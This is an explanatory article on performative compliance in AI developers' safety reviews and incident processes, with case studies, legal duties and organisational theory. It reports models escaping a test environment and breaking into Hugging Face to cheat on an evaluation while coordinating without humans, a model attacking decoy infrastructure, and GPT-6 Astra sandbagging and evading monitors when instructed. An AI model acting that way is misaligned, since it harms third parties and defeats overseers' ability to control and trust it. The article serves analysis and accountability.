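# Performative compliance with AI developers' safety reviews and incident processes

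## What safety reviews and incident processes are meant to do

Performative compliance is the practice of carrying out a procedure's visible steps, and taking credit for them, without letting the findings affect the decisions they should inform. In AI development, the charge concerns safety reviews and incident processes. In a safety review, reviewers test a new model for dangerous abilities, assess the results, and advise on or decide whether to release it. An incident process involves detecting a harmful or unintended event, then containing, investigating, reporting and correcting it.

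Safety reviews and incident processes both rest on a safety framework, a developer's published rules for assessing and responding to severe risks from its models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first framework that September. Sixteen companies promised to write one at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the frameworks of the twelve companies that had done so by December 2025. The frameworks differ a good deal. Nine set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the developer must apply stated safeguards. Nine give conditions for halting a release, and eight for halting development.

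### One model through a safety review

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on September 3, 2026, is a convenient example because OpenAI published notices during its review. The review's rules came from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets two thresholds in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. The framework defines "severe harm" as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model reaches the High threshold if it makes existing routes to such harm significantly easier, and OpenAI must then have safeguards in place before release. A model reaches the Critical threshold if it opens a new kind of route, and OpenAI then needs safeguards during development too, whether or not it plans a release.

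The first step is capability testing. OpenAI starts with automated tests and sets in advance the score on each that would suggest the model may have reached a threshold. Slower work can follow, such as expert attacks on the model, laboratory studies or assessments by outside evaluators. The tests are meant to show what a determined person could get out of the model, so OpenAI commits to testing it at its strongest settings and in a version that almost never refuses. Even then, it treats any single result as a lower bound on the model's ability. A weak test seriously undermines the review because every later step relies on the result.

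Astra's strong results on these tests are a sign of greater risk. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports a perfect score on ExploitBench, a benchmark for turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that test material had leaked into the training data, so it built a new set from 20 recent high-severity flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. On this set, Astra far outperformed its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts then tested it against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it built working attacks on both.

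Staff then compile the results into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a cross-functional group of OpenAI leaders. The group decides whether the model has crossed a threshold or more evidence is needed. Fixing thresholds in advance is meant to settle what counts as too dangerous before there is a finished product and a launch date to argue over. OpenAI describes the decision as a holistic judgement on all the evidence, including how sound the tests were, so the group can use good sense but can also read the evidence too hopefully.

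On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. By September 1 it had concluded that Astra did meet the threshold, the first of its models to do so. Under its April 2025 framework, OpenAI must halt further development at this level until it has specified safeguards and controls that meet a Critical standard. Pausing only the work that did not meet the stricter controls fits that rule if those controls were the Critical standard.

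A separate document, the Safeguards Report, covers the choice of safeguards. It sets out the ways the planned release could cause severe harm, matches each to a safeguard, gives evidence of how well the safeguard works, and estimates the remaining risk. OpenAI looks separately at harm by malicious users and harm by the model acting on its own. To address misuse, OpenAI limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers at first. It also reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests (prompts built to get around refusals), up from 59% for Sol. To address harm by the model itself, it added monitors that check Astra's reasoning and actions and can stop a task automatically. Findings about danger should change the product at this step, so the choice of safeguards should depend on the test results.

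The Safety Advisory Group can then recommend release, ask for more evidence that the safeguards work, or find them insufficient and propose other conditions. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision and may reject the advice, while a committee of the board, the Safety and Security Committee, oversees the process. Separating advice from decision has the modest purpose of making leadership accept or overrule a reasoned view. OpenAI commits to documenting the group's decision and its reasons, and employees may request a summary, so an override should be recorded, at least inside the company. With Astra, OpenAI delayed parts of development and release for several weeks and then judged that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm".

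The last step is to publish a system card with the model, reporting its tests, risks and safeguards so that outsiders can compare the decision to release it with the evidence. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) appeared on the day of release, along with a summary, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). Most of the headline findings are improvements, but one is that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. When OpenAI instructed it to evade the monitors, Astra could deliberately underperform on tests without detection, and it sometimes got past the internal monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI disclosed this weakness when it released the model, noting that the finding came largely from tests in which it had told the model to evade. On September 22, after the release, OpenAI corrected the card's scores for Astra on a health benchmark because it had misconfigured the earlier runs.

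### Who decides

At OpenAI, then, the company's leadership makes the decision. Anthropic's arrangements are harder to summarise, partly because it works under two documents, and whether it followed "its framework" can depend on which one is meant. Anthropic wrote its Frontier Compliance Framework to meet California's law and other regulatory requirements. It keeps its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary policy that may go beyond the law or differ from it.

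According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the original version of the voluntary policy committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of capability. Under the 2024 and 2025 versions, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer jointly made the final decision on whether to release a model. Anthropic substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8, provides for Risk Reports, with procedures for publication, redaction and external review. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and choose members of its board, provides a further check. Since April 2026, according to Anthropic, the Trust has been able to request an external review of a Risk Report, has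 had to approve the reviewers, and has been entitled to regular briefings, though none of these powers lets it stop a release.

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. METR quotes the company as defining them by the minimum capabilities a model would need to cause severe harm along a foreseeable path. Under version 3.0 of the company's Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, a model that has reached one of these levels can go on general release only after a corporate governance body finds the safety case adequate. A safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptable.

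At all three companies, the people who weigh the findings work for, or answer to, the business that wants to release the model. This is normal in most industries and does not prove bad faith, but it is why it matters so much whether the findings could have changed the decision.

### One event through an incident process

In July 2026 two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share open-source AI models. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) says the models exploited a security vulnerability and were reportedly looking for information that would let them cheat on an internal evaluation. OpenAI staff later said the models had worked together through message boards with no human involved. Nobody had released anything new to the public, so a process that covered only products on the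 market would have missed the event.

The first task is detection, because the other steps can't start without it. Automated monitoring, staff, users or the victim may detect an incident. The controls OpenAI adopted over the following weeks included universal monitoring of Astra's tool use inside the company, with alerts that page people who can stop the work. The purpose is speed, because a model that acts by itself can do a lot between manual checks.

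The next step is triage, when someone has to decide how serious the event is, who inside the company must know about it, and whether it meets a legal definition that starts a reporting deadline. An event that staff classify as minor may never reach the people who could act on it.

Containment stops the harm from continuing or spreading while the facts are still unclear. OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks after the incident, then resumed smaller work under stricter controls. It held back some larger runs for longer and restarted the biggest of them on August 28.

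The investigation has to establish the cause, including why the existing safeguards failed to prevent the event. OpenAI later tested the case and concluded that the safeguards it used on released products at the time would have prevented the break-in. If that is right, the weak point was the internal test environment, which an investigation would have missed if it had concluded only that the model misbehaved. Changing only the released products would not have fixed it.

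Those affected by an incident need to be notified quickly so that they can fix the vulnerability, change their passwords and keys, and check what the intruder took. Authorities need to be notified so that they can warn others and spot patterns across companies that no single developer can see. A notice that arrives after the victim has worked everything out serves neither purpose well, even if it meets a deadline.

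Correction is the last step in the process, and it needs its own test. OpenAI tightened isolation and network controls and changed its alignment training, the part of training that shapes how a model behaves. It then took the hardest tasks from the evaluation the models were running during the Hugging Face incident and planted decoy targets around them, to see whether a model would attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of doing its task. Without production safeguards, Sol went after the decoys in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. This is good evidence that one failure has stopped recurring in Astra, but weaker evidence about less similar failures. On September 9, OpenAI added a caution to the system card that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

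### The legal duties in late 2026

Until recently all of this was voluntary. California changed that with the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and puts its heaviest duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. These large developers must publish a safety framework, comply with it, and explain any material change to it within 30 days. With each new model, they must publish summaries of their risk assessments and of the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, which can go in a system card. They must also send the state summaries of the risks from internal use of their models, by default every three months.

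The act largely lets each company decide what goes in its framework. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, explains that because companies hold much of the expertise, the state trusts them to design their own risk management, requires them to disclose the evidence, and gives public bodies the means to check it. The approach has spread to New York and Illinois. Its weakness is that holding companies to their own rules gives them a reason to write rules that are easy to keep.

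New York's law is the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which is not yet in force. The governor signed it in December 2025 and signed an amended version on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), closely follows California's law, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) shows the same thresholds for computing power and revenue in both. The European Union's AI Act binds companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU, and a Code of Practice from July 2025 gives them a voluntary way to show that they comply.

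| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | AI Act duties since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from determining that it occurred, or from learning facts that support a reasonable belief | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm |
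| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | No separate deadline |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | Under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The American deadlines apply only to a "critical safety incident", which is defined narrowly. The definition covers theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or loss of control of a model, if either results in death or bodily injury. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which the California Legislature ties to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Finally, it covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside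 a test designed to provoke that, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face, with no injuries and no damage on that scale, could qualify only under this last category. The Code's shortest deadline, two days, is for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Its five-day deadline is for serious cybersecurity breaches, a category that seems to fit such a break-in better.

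OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025. In August 2026 it asked California to go further than the bill and require monitoring for break-ins and similar events during model training and evaluation. One outside executive told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the costs could also protect OpenAI from smaller competitors.

Some duties directly address pretence. Both American acts forbid a large developer to make a materially false or misleading statement about its compliance with its framework, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. They treat this separately from failing to follow the framework. In both states only the attorney general can sue for the penalties. SB 53 also protects employees responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents if they report a violation or a serious danger. Large developers must give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel and monthly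 updates on the company's response. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, and from 2027 the state will publish only anonymised totals, so outsiders will usually be unable to tell whether a company reported a given event.

New York's act requires somewhat more than California's. A large developer must describe "in detail" how it handles each risk task, whereas California requires it to describe how it "approaches" each one. In New York, the developer must also file a disclosure statement and renew it every two years. A new office within New York's financial regulator will run the system and may write further rules, including rules on information after an incident.

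The EU Code covers the review itself in the most detail. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template drawn mainly from the Code. Under the template, a developer runs light tests each time effective computing power doubles during training and a full assessment before the model reaches the market. The developer repeats the full assessment at least every six months for its most capable models, with some exceptions. The Code also requires at least one risk tier that the model has not reached, so that companies consider the next danger in advance.

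California may soon tighten its AI safety rules. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom, who had vetoed a tougher bill two years earlier, ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). The recommendations, published on November 18, are only proposals. They would have the state, rather than the companies, set baseline standards, require independent testing through training and deployment, widen incident reporting, and let the state order a dangerous model shut down (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*). Two bills that Newsom had recently signed will set up a framework for independent organisations that verify AI safety and a state registry of AI auditors.

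## What makes compliance performative

Most of the legal duties on AI developers concern steps: publish a framework, assess the model, report an incident within so many days. Outsiders have trouble checking even those. According to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025), it is often unclear whether AI companies follow their own frameworks at all. Performative compliance is harder still to detect, because the developer does take the steps. The fault lies in how the steps relate to the decision. A developer complies performatively with a safety review or an incident process when four conditions hold together:

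1. The developer carries out the visible steps of the procedure.
2. The decision lacks sensitivity to findings: it would have been the same if the review or investigation had found something different.
3. The developer takes credit as if the procedure had served its purpose.
4. The people in charge know that the findings cannot change the decision, or do not care whether they can.

A decision is sensitive to findings if different findings would have changed it. Checking whether the launch plan changed is not enough to establish this, because a plan may stay the same after a good review even though bad results would have stopped it. A decision can also be sensitive when leaders reject the reviewers' advice. OpenAI's leadership, for example, can overrule its Safety Advisory Group, and that decision is still sensitive if a worse report would have persuaded leadership to hold the model back.

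A visible change is useful evidence that safety results affect a developer's decisions. OpenAI's pause of some internal work on GPT-6 Astra is good evidence that its decisions respond to alarming cyber results, but much weaker evidence that they respond to other kinds of alarming results.

A review can have outcomes other than approval or rejection. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) quotes one developer's policy under which a leadership team may approve a release, require further testing or halt it. Findings can also change the safeguards, the release date or who gets access. If a review could never stop a launch but regularly leads to stronger safeguards, it is fair to object that its findings could not affect whether the launch went ahead, but not to call the whole review a sham.

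The wording is best read as counting only findings that the procedure could return. Suppose managers would act on any alarming result, but pick tests that cannot produce one. On a literal reading, their decision is sensitive to the findings, because an alarming result would have changed it. But they had already settled the decision by picking tests that every model would pass.

### Why each condition is needed

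Compliance is performative only if the developer carries out the visible steps. A developer that skips its tests has committed an ordinary breach if it says so, and fraud, a simpler offence, if it makes up the scores. Doreen McBarnet (2001), in *When Compliance Is Not the Solution but the Problem*, a paper on tax avoidance, classes invented expenses as plain non-compliance, alongside smuggling undeclared cash out of the country in a suitcase.

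Performative compliance misleads people about what a review's findings were for, even if every number in the system card is true, whereas fabrication misleads them about what the review found. An outsider with access to the model can expose a false score by running the test again, but cannot learn from a rerun whether anyone would have acted on a worse score. A company can do both, for instance by altering a bad result because the launch date cannot move.

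If the decision is sensitive to findings, what remains is a working review that the company advertises, and there is nothing wrong with that.

The condition about credit excludes developers that openly disregard their test results. A developer might test its model, publish the scores, and state that it would have released the model whatever the scores were. This may be reckless, and it may breach a framework that promised otherwise, but it doesn't mislead anyone. In practice, developers easily meet the condition without boasting. Publishing a system card under a framework that promises to act on test results is enough, because readers will assume that the results informed the release.

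The last condition, about knowledge or indifference, separates a sham from an honest procedure that does not work. Such procedures are common, and the best account of them comes from safety engineering. *Probative Blindness and False Assurance about Safety* (Rae and Alexander, 2017) describes checks that inspire far more confidence than their ability to reveal real problems justifies. One of its cases is the Boeing 787 battery. The manufacturer scanned every battery for stray debris and wrinkles in the windings, and rejected fewer than one in a hundred. After two batteries failed in January 2013, investigators found that the scanners' resolution was too coarse to show either defect. This was an honest failure if the staff believed in the scans, but the same scans would have been performative if a manager had known about the resolution and kept them going for the sake of the paperwork.

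In another of their cases, the check did show signs of a problem. Before the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, killing 11 people, its crew tested the cement that sealed the well by lowering the pressure in the drill pipe. A rise in pressure would mean a leak, and the pressure kept rising. The crew decided that the surrounding fluid was squeezing the pipe, ran a different test on a smaller line, and accepted that as a pass, although the pressure in the drill pipe was still high. They expected the well to be sound and interpreted the results to fit. The results had almost no chance of changing their decision, but they do not seem to have been pretending.

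Rae and Alexander's concept also differs from performative compliance because it concerns belief. They use a separate category for any check that made people more aware of a danger but did not lead to an effective response. Leaders who learn from a review that their model is dangerous, and still release it on the planned day, may well have complied performatively, but they were not blind in Rae and Alexander's sense.

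A sincere but underfunded review is harder to classify. Three people with a week to test a powerful model will miss things, and Rae and Alexander count a lack of capacity among the causes of empty checks. But leaders may be ready to act on whatever the three people find. Whether the review is performative depends on why the team is small and what the leaders know. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024) suggests that prosecutors judging a company ask whether compliance staff requested more resources, whether the company refused, and on what grounds. It also suggests comparing the resources for managing risk with those for pursuing business. A start-up that cannot afford more testers differs from a rich company that turned down its testers' request. Underfunding becomes performative once the people who hold the budget know that the team cannot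 find what it is looking for and still cite its approval.

The definition has to include "do not care" as well as "know", because otherwise a chief executive could escape the charge by never asking. Not caring is a higher bar than carelessness, since someone who wrongly assumes that a review works, but would fix it on learning otherwise, does care. A harmful incident after a release does not by itself show that the review was a sham. The Justice Department likewise tells prosecutors that misconduct does not by itself show that a compliance programme was ineffective.

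### Safetywashing and creative compliance

Safetywashing means presenting other work as progress on safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) uses the word for passing off gains in general ability as gains in safety. The paper calculates a general capability score for each of 26 chat models from a dozen standard benchmarks, then measures how closely results on safety benchmarks follow that score. MT-Bench, a test of how well a chatbot's answers match human preferences, had a 78.7% correlation with general capability, higher than the 67.5% average correlation between two capability benchmarks. A developer could therefore train a larger model and report better "alignment" without doing any safety work.

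Safetywashing and performative compliance both earn undeserved credit, but safetywashing requires no review or decision, and a researcher can do it by mistake. A developer might run a release review that could stop a launch even if its safety research is mostly repackaged capability work, and excellent research doesn't guarantee such a review.

Creative compliance is McBarnet's term for keeping to the letter of a rule while defeating its purpose. Her clearest example is the "orphan subsidiary", which well-known British companies used in the 1980s. The law required a parent company to include its subsidiaries' losses and debts in its accounts. It counted a company as a subsidiary if the parent owned more than half of its equity or controlled who sat on its board. So the parent and its bank would each take exactly half of the shares and appoint half of the directors, but the parent's directors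 would get two votes to the bank's one. The parent controlled the company, but the company was not legally its subsidiary, so the debts stayed out of the parent's accounts.

An AI developer would be practicing creative compliance if its framework required a full review before any "general release" and it described a launch to a million users as a research preview. It would be arguing, perhaps openly, that it owed no review, rather than staging one. In performative compliance, the developer accepts that the rule applies but follows the procedure only for show. Part of the appeal of creative compliance is that it can survive exposure. McBarnet notes that a tax scheme may fail in court without anyone calling it a fraud. Performative compliance, however, depends on people believing that the procedure was real.

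Creative and performative compliance can overlap where companies write their own rules, as AI developers largely do. If a developer sets its capability thresholds so high that no foreseeable model could reach them, it is using the drafting of the rules to comply creatively. If it then runs the tests and announces that its model has passed, its compliance is also performative.

Legal scholars also write of "cosmetic compliance", a term from Krawiec's *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance*. Krawiec objects that US law reduces the liability of companies that can show "effective" internal compliance structures, although growing evidence suggests that these structures do not deter misconduct. This criticism is about results, so it could apply even to companies that mean well.

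### Four invented cases

A perfect pass rate is, on its own, poor evidence of whether compliance is performative, because both a sham review and a run of safe models would produce one. Suppose a developer has reviewed ten models and released all ten on time. If the tests could have found dangerous abilities, the models had none, and the developer would have held back any model that had them, then every release decision was sensitive to the findings and the compliance was genuine. The same caution applies to a question the Justice Department suggests, whether compliance concerns have ever stopped or modified a deal. An example of such a deal is reassuring, but the lack of one means little if no concern ever arose.

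In the second case, reviewers spend six weeks carefully testing a model whose launch date the chief executive has already fixed. They believe in their work and report honestly. Whether the review is a sham depends on what "fixed" means. An American court has ruled on a closely related question.

The Ninth Circuit's *Metcalf v. Daley* (2000) concerned the Makah, a Native American tribe that wanted to resume whaling after seventy years. In March 1996 the federal agency NOAA signed a contract to seek an international whaling quota for the tribe. It produced a draft environmental assessment in August 1997. On October 13 it signed a second contract, and four days later it issued the final assessment, which found no significant impact. Two of the three judges held that the assessment came too late. The majority wrote that officials may prefer an outcome before they assess it but may not irreversibly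 commit to it first. NOAA could have made its promise conditional on the assessment but did not.

Judge Kleinfeld, dissenting, accepted the rule about irreversible commitments but disagreed with how the majority applied it. NOAA still had to issue regulations before anyone could hunt a whale, so in his view it had not made an irreversible commitment. He also objected that the majority had thrown out the assessment without finding anything wrong with it.

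On either view, a launch date on a calendar is only a preference. A contract to deliver the model on that date, with heavy penalties and no exception for safety, comes much closer to deciding the release in advance. Kleinfeld's argument is a useful check here, because the date has not settled the matter if someone with real power to refuse must still approve the release. His complaint about the assessment itself is a weaker answer to a charge of performative compliance, since even a flawless report can have no influence on the decision.

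If the launch date cannot move, the findings cannot change the safeguards, and the chief executive knows this but still cites the review at the launch, then the compliance is performative, even though none of the reviewers is pretending. The charge is against the people who decide. The court in *Metcalf* ruled on the timing and did not need to find that any official had pretended, so the case helps in judging whether a decision was already closed but helps little in judging what anyone knew.

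The third case is an executive who would have stopped the launch after reading the safety report, but never opened it. The decision was not sensitive to the findings, even though the executive was willing to be persuaded. The launch would have gone ahead whatever the report contained, unless a finding was so alarming that staff would have raised it with the executive in person. Whether the case counts as performative depends on why the executive didn't read the report. An executive who believed that staff would raise anything serious made an honest but careless mistake. One who habitually left such reports unread, and told the public that the safety team had signed off, did not care whether the findings could affect the decision.

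Rae and Alexander quote a real exchange of this kind. In 2009 the Australian government launched a home insulation scheme in which four installers died. At the later inquiry, counsel asked the responsible minister whether it had been necessary to find out how high the remaining risk was. The minister said no, because the briefing described how officials proposed to manage the risks and the department was responsible for highlighting anything further. Senior people have to rely on their staff, so this is a reasonable defence, but it is weaker if they had reason to think the staff were not looking for problems.

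Finally, suppose a developer files an incident report with the state one day before the fifteen-day deadline, and nobody at the company does anything else. The report is accurate and may be useful, since it lets the authorities warn others. But an incident process should also lead to containment, investigation and repair, and those decisions were closed. If the developer tells its customers that it has "handled the incident in line with our process", and its managers know that nobody has looked for the cause, all four conditions hold. If it claims only to have filed the report, it has only failed to do the rest. If staff investigated and found nothing to repair, doing nothing more was the right response.

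American prosecutors similarly distinguish between reporting a problem and fixing it. The law firm Paul, Weiss' *DOJ Releases First-Ever Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* explains that the Justice Department's 2026 policy still expects companies to analyse and address the root causes of misconduct.

### Whose intention counts

It can be hard to say what a company "knows" or has "committed itself to", because the people in it may know and intend different things. The safety team may be sincere and the sales staff impatient, while the board has heard only a summary. In the Australian insulation scheme, for example, the department hired outside consultants to help assess the risks. The consultants later maintained that they were not experts in the risks and had only run the process. The department's representatives maintained that they were not experts either, and had hired the consultants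 for that reason. Quite possibly, nobody involved knew that the assessment lacked substance, in which case it was not a sham on anyone's part.

One reply is to judge a company's commitment by its budgets, powers and decisions, which leave traces, rather than by its state of mind. The Justice Department's guidance directs prosecutors to do this when they distinguish a working programme from a "paper program". They look at the seniority of compliance staff, their access to the board, their funding, and whether managers kept up their commitment when it conflicted with business goals. Schedules are also evidence. Rae and Alexander observe that organisations draw up even their plans on the assumption that safety checks will find nothing. A launch plan that leaves no time to fix a problem suggests that nobody expected the review to matter, whatever the company's stated values.

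This answers the objection about commitment well, but the objection about knowledge only in part. Rae and Alexander warn that, in hindsight, actions alone cannot show whether people behaved reasonably on false beliefs or unreasonably on true ones. They avoid this problem by assuming that everyone acted reasonably, but someone investigating a possible sham cannot assume that. A tight schedule may show that the decision was not open to change, but showing that the people in charge knew, or did not care, requires evidence about them personally, such as a warning that reached them or a refusal they explained.

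In his dissent, Kleinfeld also warned that if judges treat a recorded preference as a sign of bad faith, officials will stop recording their preferences and convey them by "winks and nods". So the condition about knowledge should apply to identifiable people with the power to change the decision. If no such person knew or was indifferent, the review is a failed procedure, but it starts to become a sham once someone in charge learns that it is empty and leaves it as it is.

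### Which findings ought to matter

The other objection is that a decision can be more or less sensitive to a review's findings. Even a cynical management would probably hold back a model that wiped the company's own servers during testing, and a conscientious one would not postpone a launch because a score moved by half a point. A standard that requires only that some finding could change the decision would count almost every review as genuine, while one that requires every finding to change it would count almost none.

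The definition therefore needs to specify which findings ought to matter. One source is the developer's own framework, since a company that publishes a capability threshold has told the public which results should change its conduct and can fairly be held to them. Another is the law. METR's *Frontier AI Regulations* sets out the risks that large developers must assess under California's SB 53 and those that signatories must assess under the EU's Code of Practice. Both lists include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and models that escape human control. California's also includes AI systems that commit murder, assault, extortion or theft on their own, and the Code's includes harmful manipulation. If a review's findings on one of these subjects could never affect anything, the review is closed to findings that matter, even if it responds to complaints about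 tone.

The legal lists name subjects without saying how bad a result must be, and the developers' frameworks are uneven. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that leading developers' frameworks had "weak teeth" and sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds and clear decision authority. A developer's own thresholds also cannot be the only standard, because a company could then make any review pass as genuine by setting thresholds that no result would meet. Someone has to judge which results a reasonable reviewer would take seriously, and fair-minded people will disagree about borderline results.

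They should disagree much less about a result that crosses the developer's own published threshold. If such a result would not have changed the decision, the decision was closed by the developer's own standard. It also helps to make the charge specific. Rae and Alexander treat blindness as a property of a particular check, done by particular people at a particular time, and performative compliance is best treated the same way. A developer may be open to findings about biological weapons but not about cyberattacks, or open in spring but not in the week before a rival's launch.

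The response also has to be proportionate to the finding. A developer that responds to a finding of severe danger by adding a paragraph to the system card has technically changed something, but if its framework called for new safeguards or a halt, the finding did not change the decision that mattered.

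## Why organisations keep a procedure and drop its purpose

A review that cannot change a decision still takes money and staff time. Since the 1970s, sociologists have studied why organisations keep such procedures, mostly by looking at schools, hospitals and large companies. Their basic answer is that a procedure can be worth having even if it does not work, because outsiders give money, permission and trust to organisations that have it.

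### Procedures as ceremony

The classic statement is Meyer and Rowan's *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977). Modern societies have firm ideas about what a proper organisation contains, such as a personnel department or a research unit. Meyer and Rowan call these ideas myths because people take their value for granted instead of checking whether they improve the work. An organisation that adopts them gains legitimacy and resources, which make it more likely to survive. It also has a defence if something goes wrong, since using the accepted techniques "displays responsibility and avoids claims of negligence".

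The accepted procedures often get in the way of the work. General rules fit particular cases badly, and safety inspectors can cause intolerable delays. But an organisation loses support if it refuses the procedure, and undermines its own standing if it openly admits that the procedure doesn't suit its work. It is easier to decouple the two, keeping the formal procedure without letting it govern daily work. Managers delegate to professionals and avoid looking closely, goals become vague, and hospitals try to ignore data on cure rates. Inspections become ceremonial too, because a real one would expose the gap between the procedure and the work.

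Meyer and Rowan expect the most decoupling where outsiders cannot easily judge the product. A customer can inspect a car, but it is much harder to show that a school has failed to educate a graduate. Programmers can soon tell whether an AI model writes good code, but they have no practical way of telling whether it could help someone build a weapon. If Meyer and Rowan are right, an AI company's safety procedures should be more prone to decoupling than its product testing.

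Decoupling usually means a gap between policy and practice, as when an AI developer skips a test it promised to run. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, argue that this usual idea obscures a more common and more serious gap between means and ends, in which an organisation does what its rules require but the link between that activity and the goal is unclear. A developer has this second kind of gap when it faithfully runs a test too weak to detect the danger. Bromley and Powell say that demands for accountability and transparency push organisations to bring practice into line with policy. Where nobody can tell whether the practice works, trying to monitor it makes internal structures more complex, keeps the organisation in permanent reform, and often diverts resources from its core goals. California's SB 53 puts this kind of pressure on large AI developers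 by requiring them to follow the frameworks they publish, which should make skipped tests rarer but does much less to prevent weak ones.

Michael Power, an accounting scholar, made a similar argument about auditors in *The Audit Society* (1997). Auditors cannot watch all of an organisation's work, so they check its internal control systems. Organisations respond by building systems that are easy to audit, and people take comfort from the result whether or not the work has improved. Drew Rae and David Provan raise the same doubt about safety departments in *Safety Work versus the Safety of Work* (2019). They distinguish safety work, which is what people do in the name of safety, including meetings and paperwork, from the safety of the operation. Much of this work has other uses, such as reassuring managers or satisfying a regulator, so it can continue for years without evidence that it prevents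 accidents.

The law can reinforce the habit. Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, studied how American employers responded to civil rights laws that banned discrimination but said little about what compliance involved. *Decoupling Policy from Practice* (Westphal and Zajac, 2001) cites a case she and her colleagues described, in which a small liberal arts college's affirmative action officer issued policy statements that met the legal requirements while keeping discretion over hiring and promotion. Edelman's larger argument is that as such policies spread, judges came to treat having one as evidence of fair treatment, often without asking whether it worked, so employers' own idea of compliance became part of the law. The reduced liability that Krawiec objects to adds a financial motive, since a company gains by building the cheapest compliance structure a court will accept. A judge deciding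 whether an AI developer followed an adequate framework will probably look at what other developers do, so the pattern Edelman described could easily recur.

These accounts differ over who is being misled. Edelman argues that judges mistake the policy for the practice. Meyer and Rowan think hardly anyone needs to be deceived, because insiders and outsiders cooperate in overlooking whatever doesn't fit. Decoupling theory normally assumes that policymakers expect organisations to take the practices they promote seriously, but Ramoglou, Jayasekera and Soobaroyen (2024) argue in *Do Policymakers Mean What They Say?* that this is often wrong. Where they are right, an empty procedure may be roughly what the authorities expected, and it is harder to put all the blame on the company.

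### Share buybacks that companies announced and did not make

Much of the early evidence for decoupling came from case studies, which could show that it happened but not which organisations were prone to it. Westphal and Zajac examined that question using share buybacks, in which a company purchases its own shares. This returns cash to investors that managers might otherwise spend on expansion or perks. In the late 1980s investors wanted more control over managers, and share prices usually rose when a company announced a buyback plan. A plan stated how many shares the company could buy but not when, so managers could announce one and then buy very little.

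Westphal and Zajac followed 412 large and medium-sized American companies from 1985 to 1991. Between September 1986 and December 1990 these companies adopted 544 share buyback plans, compared with 148 in the previous five years. In an average year of a plan, a company bought 9% of the shares it could have bought. Because a plan could run for several years, this yearly figure overstates the shortfall. By another of their measures, which gives a rough idea of the total, companies that shared directors with the sample bought an average of about two-fifths of the shares in their plans.

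Companies bought less when the chief executive had more power over the board, which fits the idea that managers wanted to keep control of the cash. The measure of power combined how long the chief executive had served compared with the directors, how many directors had joined later, whether the chief executive also chaired the board, and how much stock the directors owned. The effect was small. When the chief executive was about one standard deviation more powerful, the yearly purchase rate was 0.4 percentage points lower.

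Connections between boards mattered more. A company that shared directors with firms that had bought nothing under their own plans bought about 2 percentage points less a year than one that shared directors with firms that had bought everything. The difference was larger at companies with powerful chief executives. Westphal and Zajac conclude that directors learned from other boards that an announcement could be enough. But similar companies may choose similar directors, which would produce some of the same pattern without any learning.

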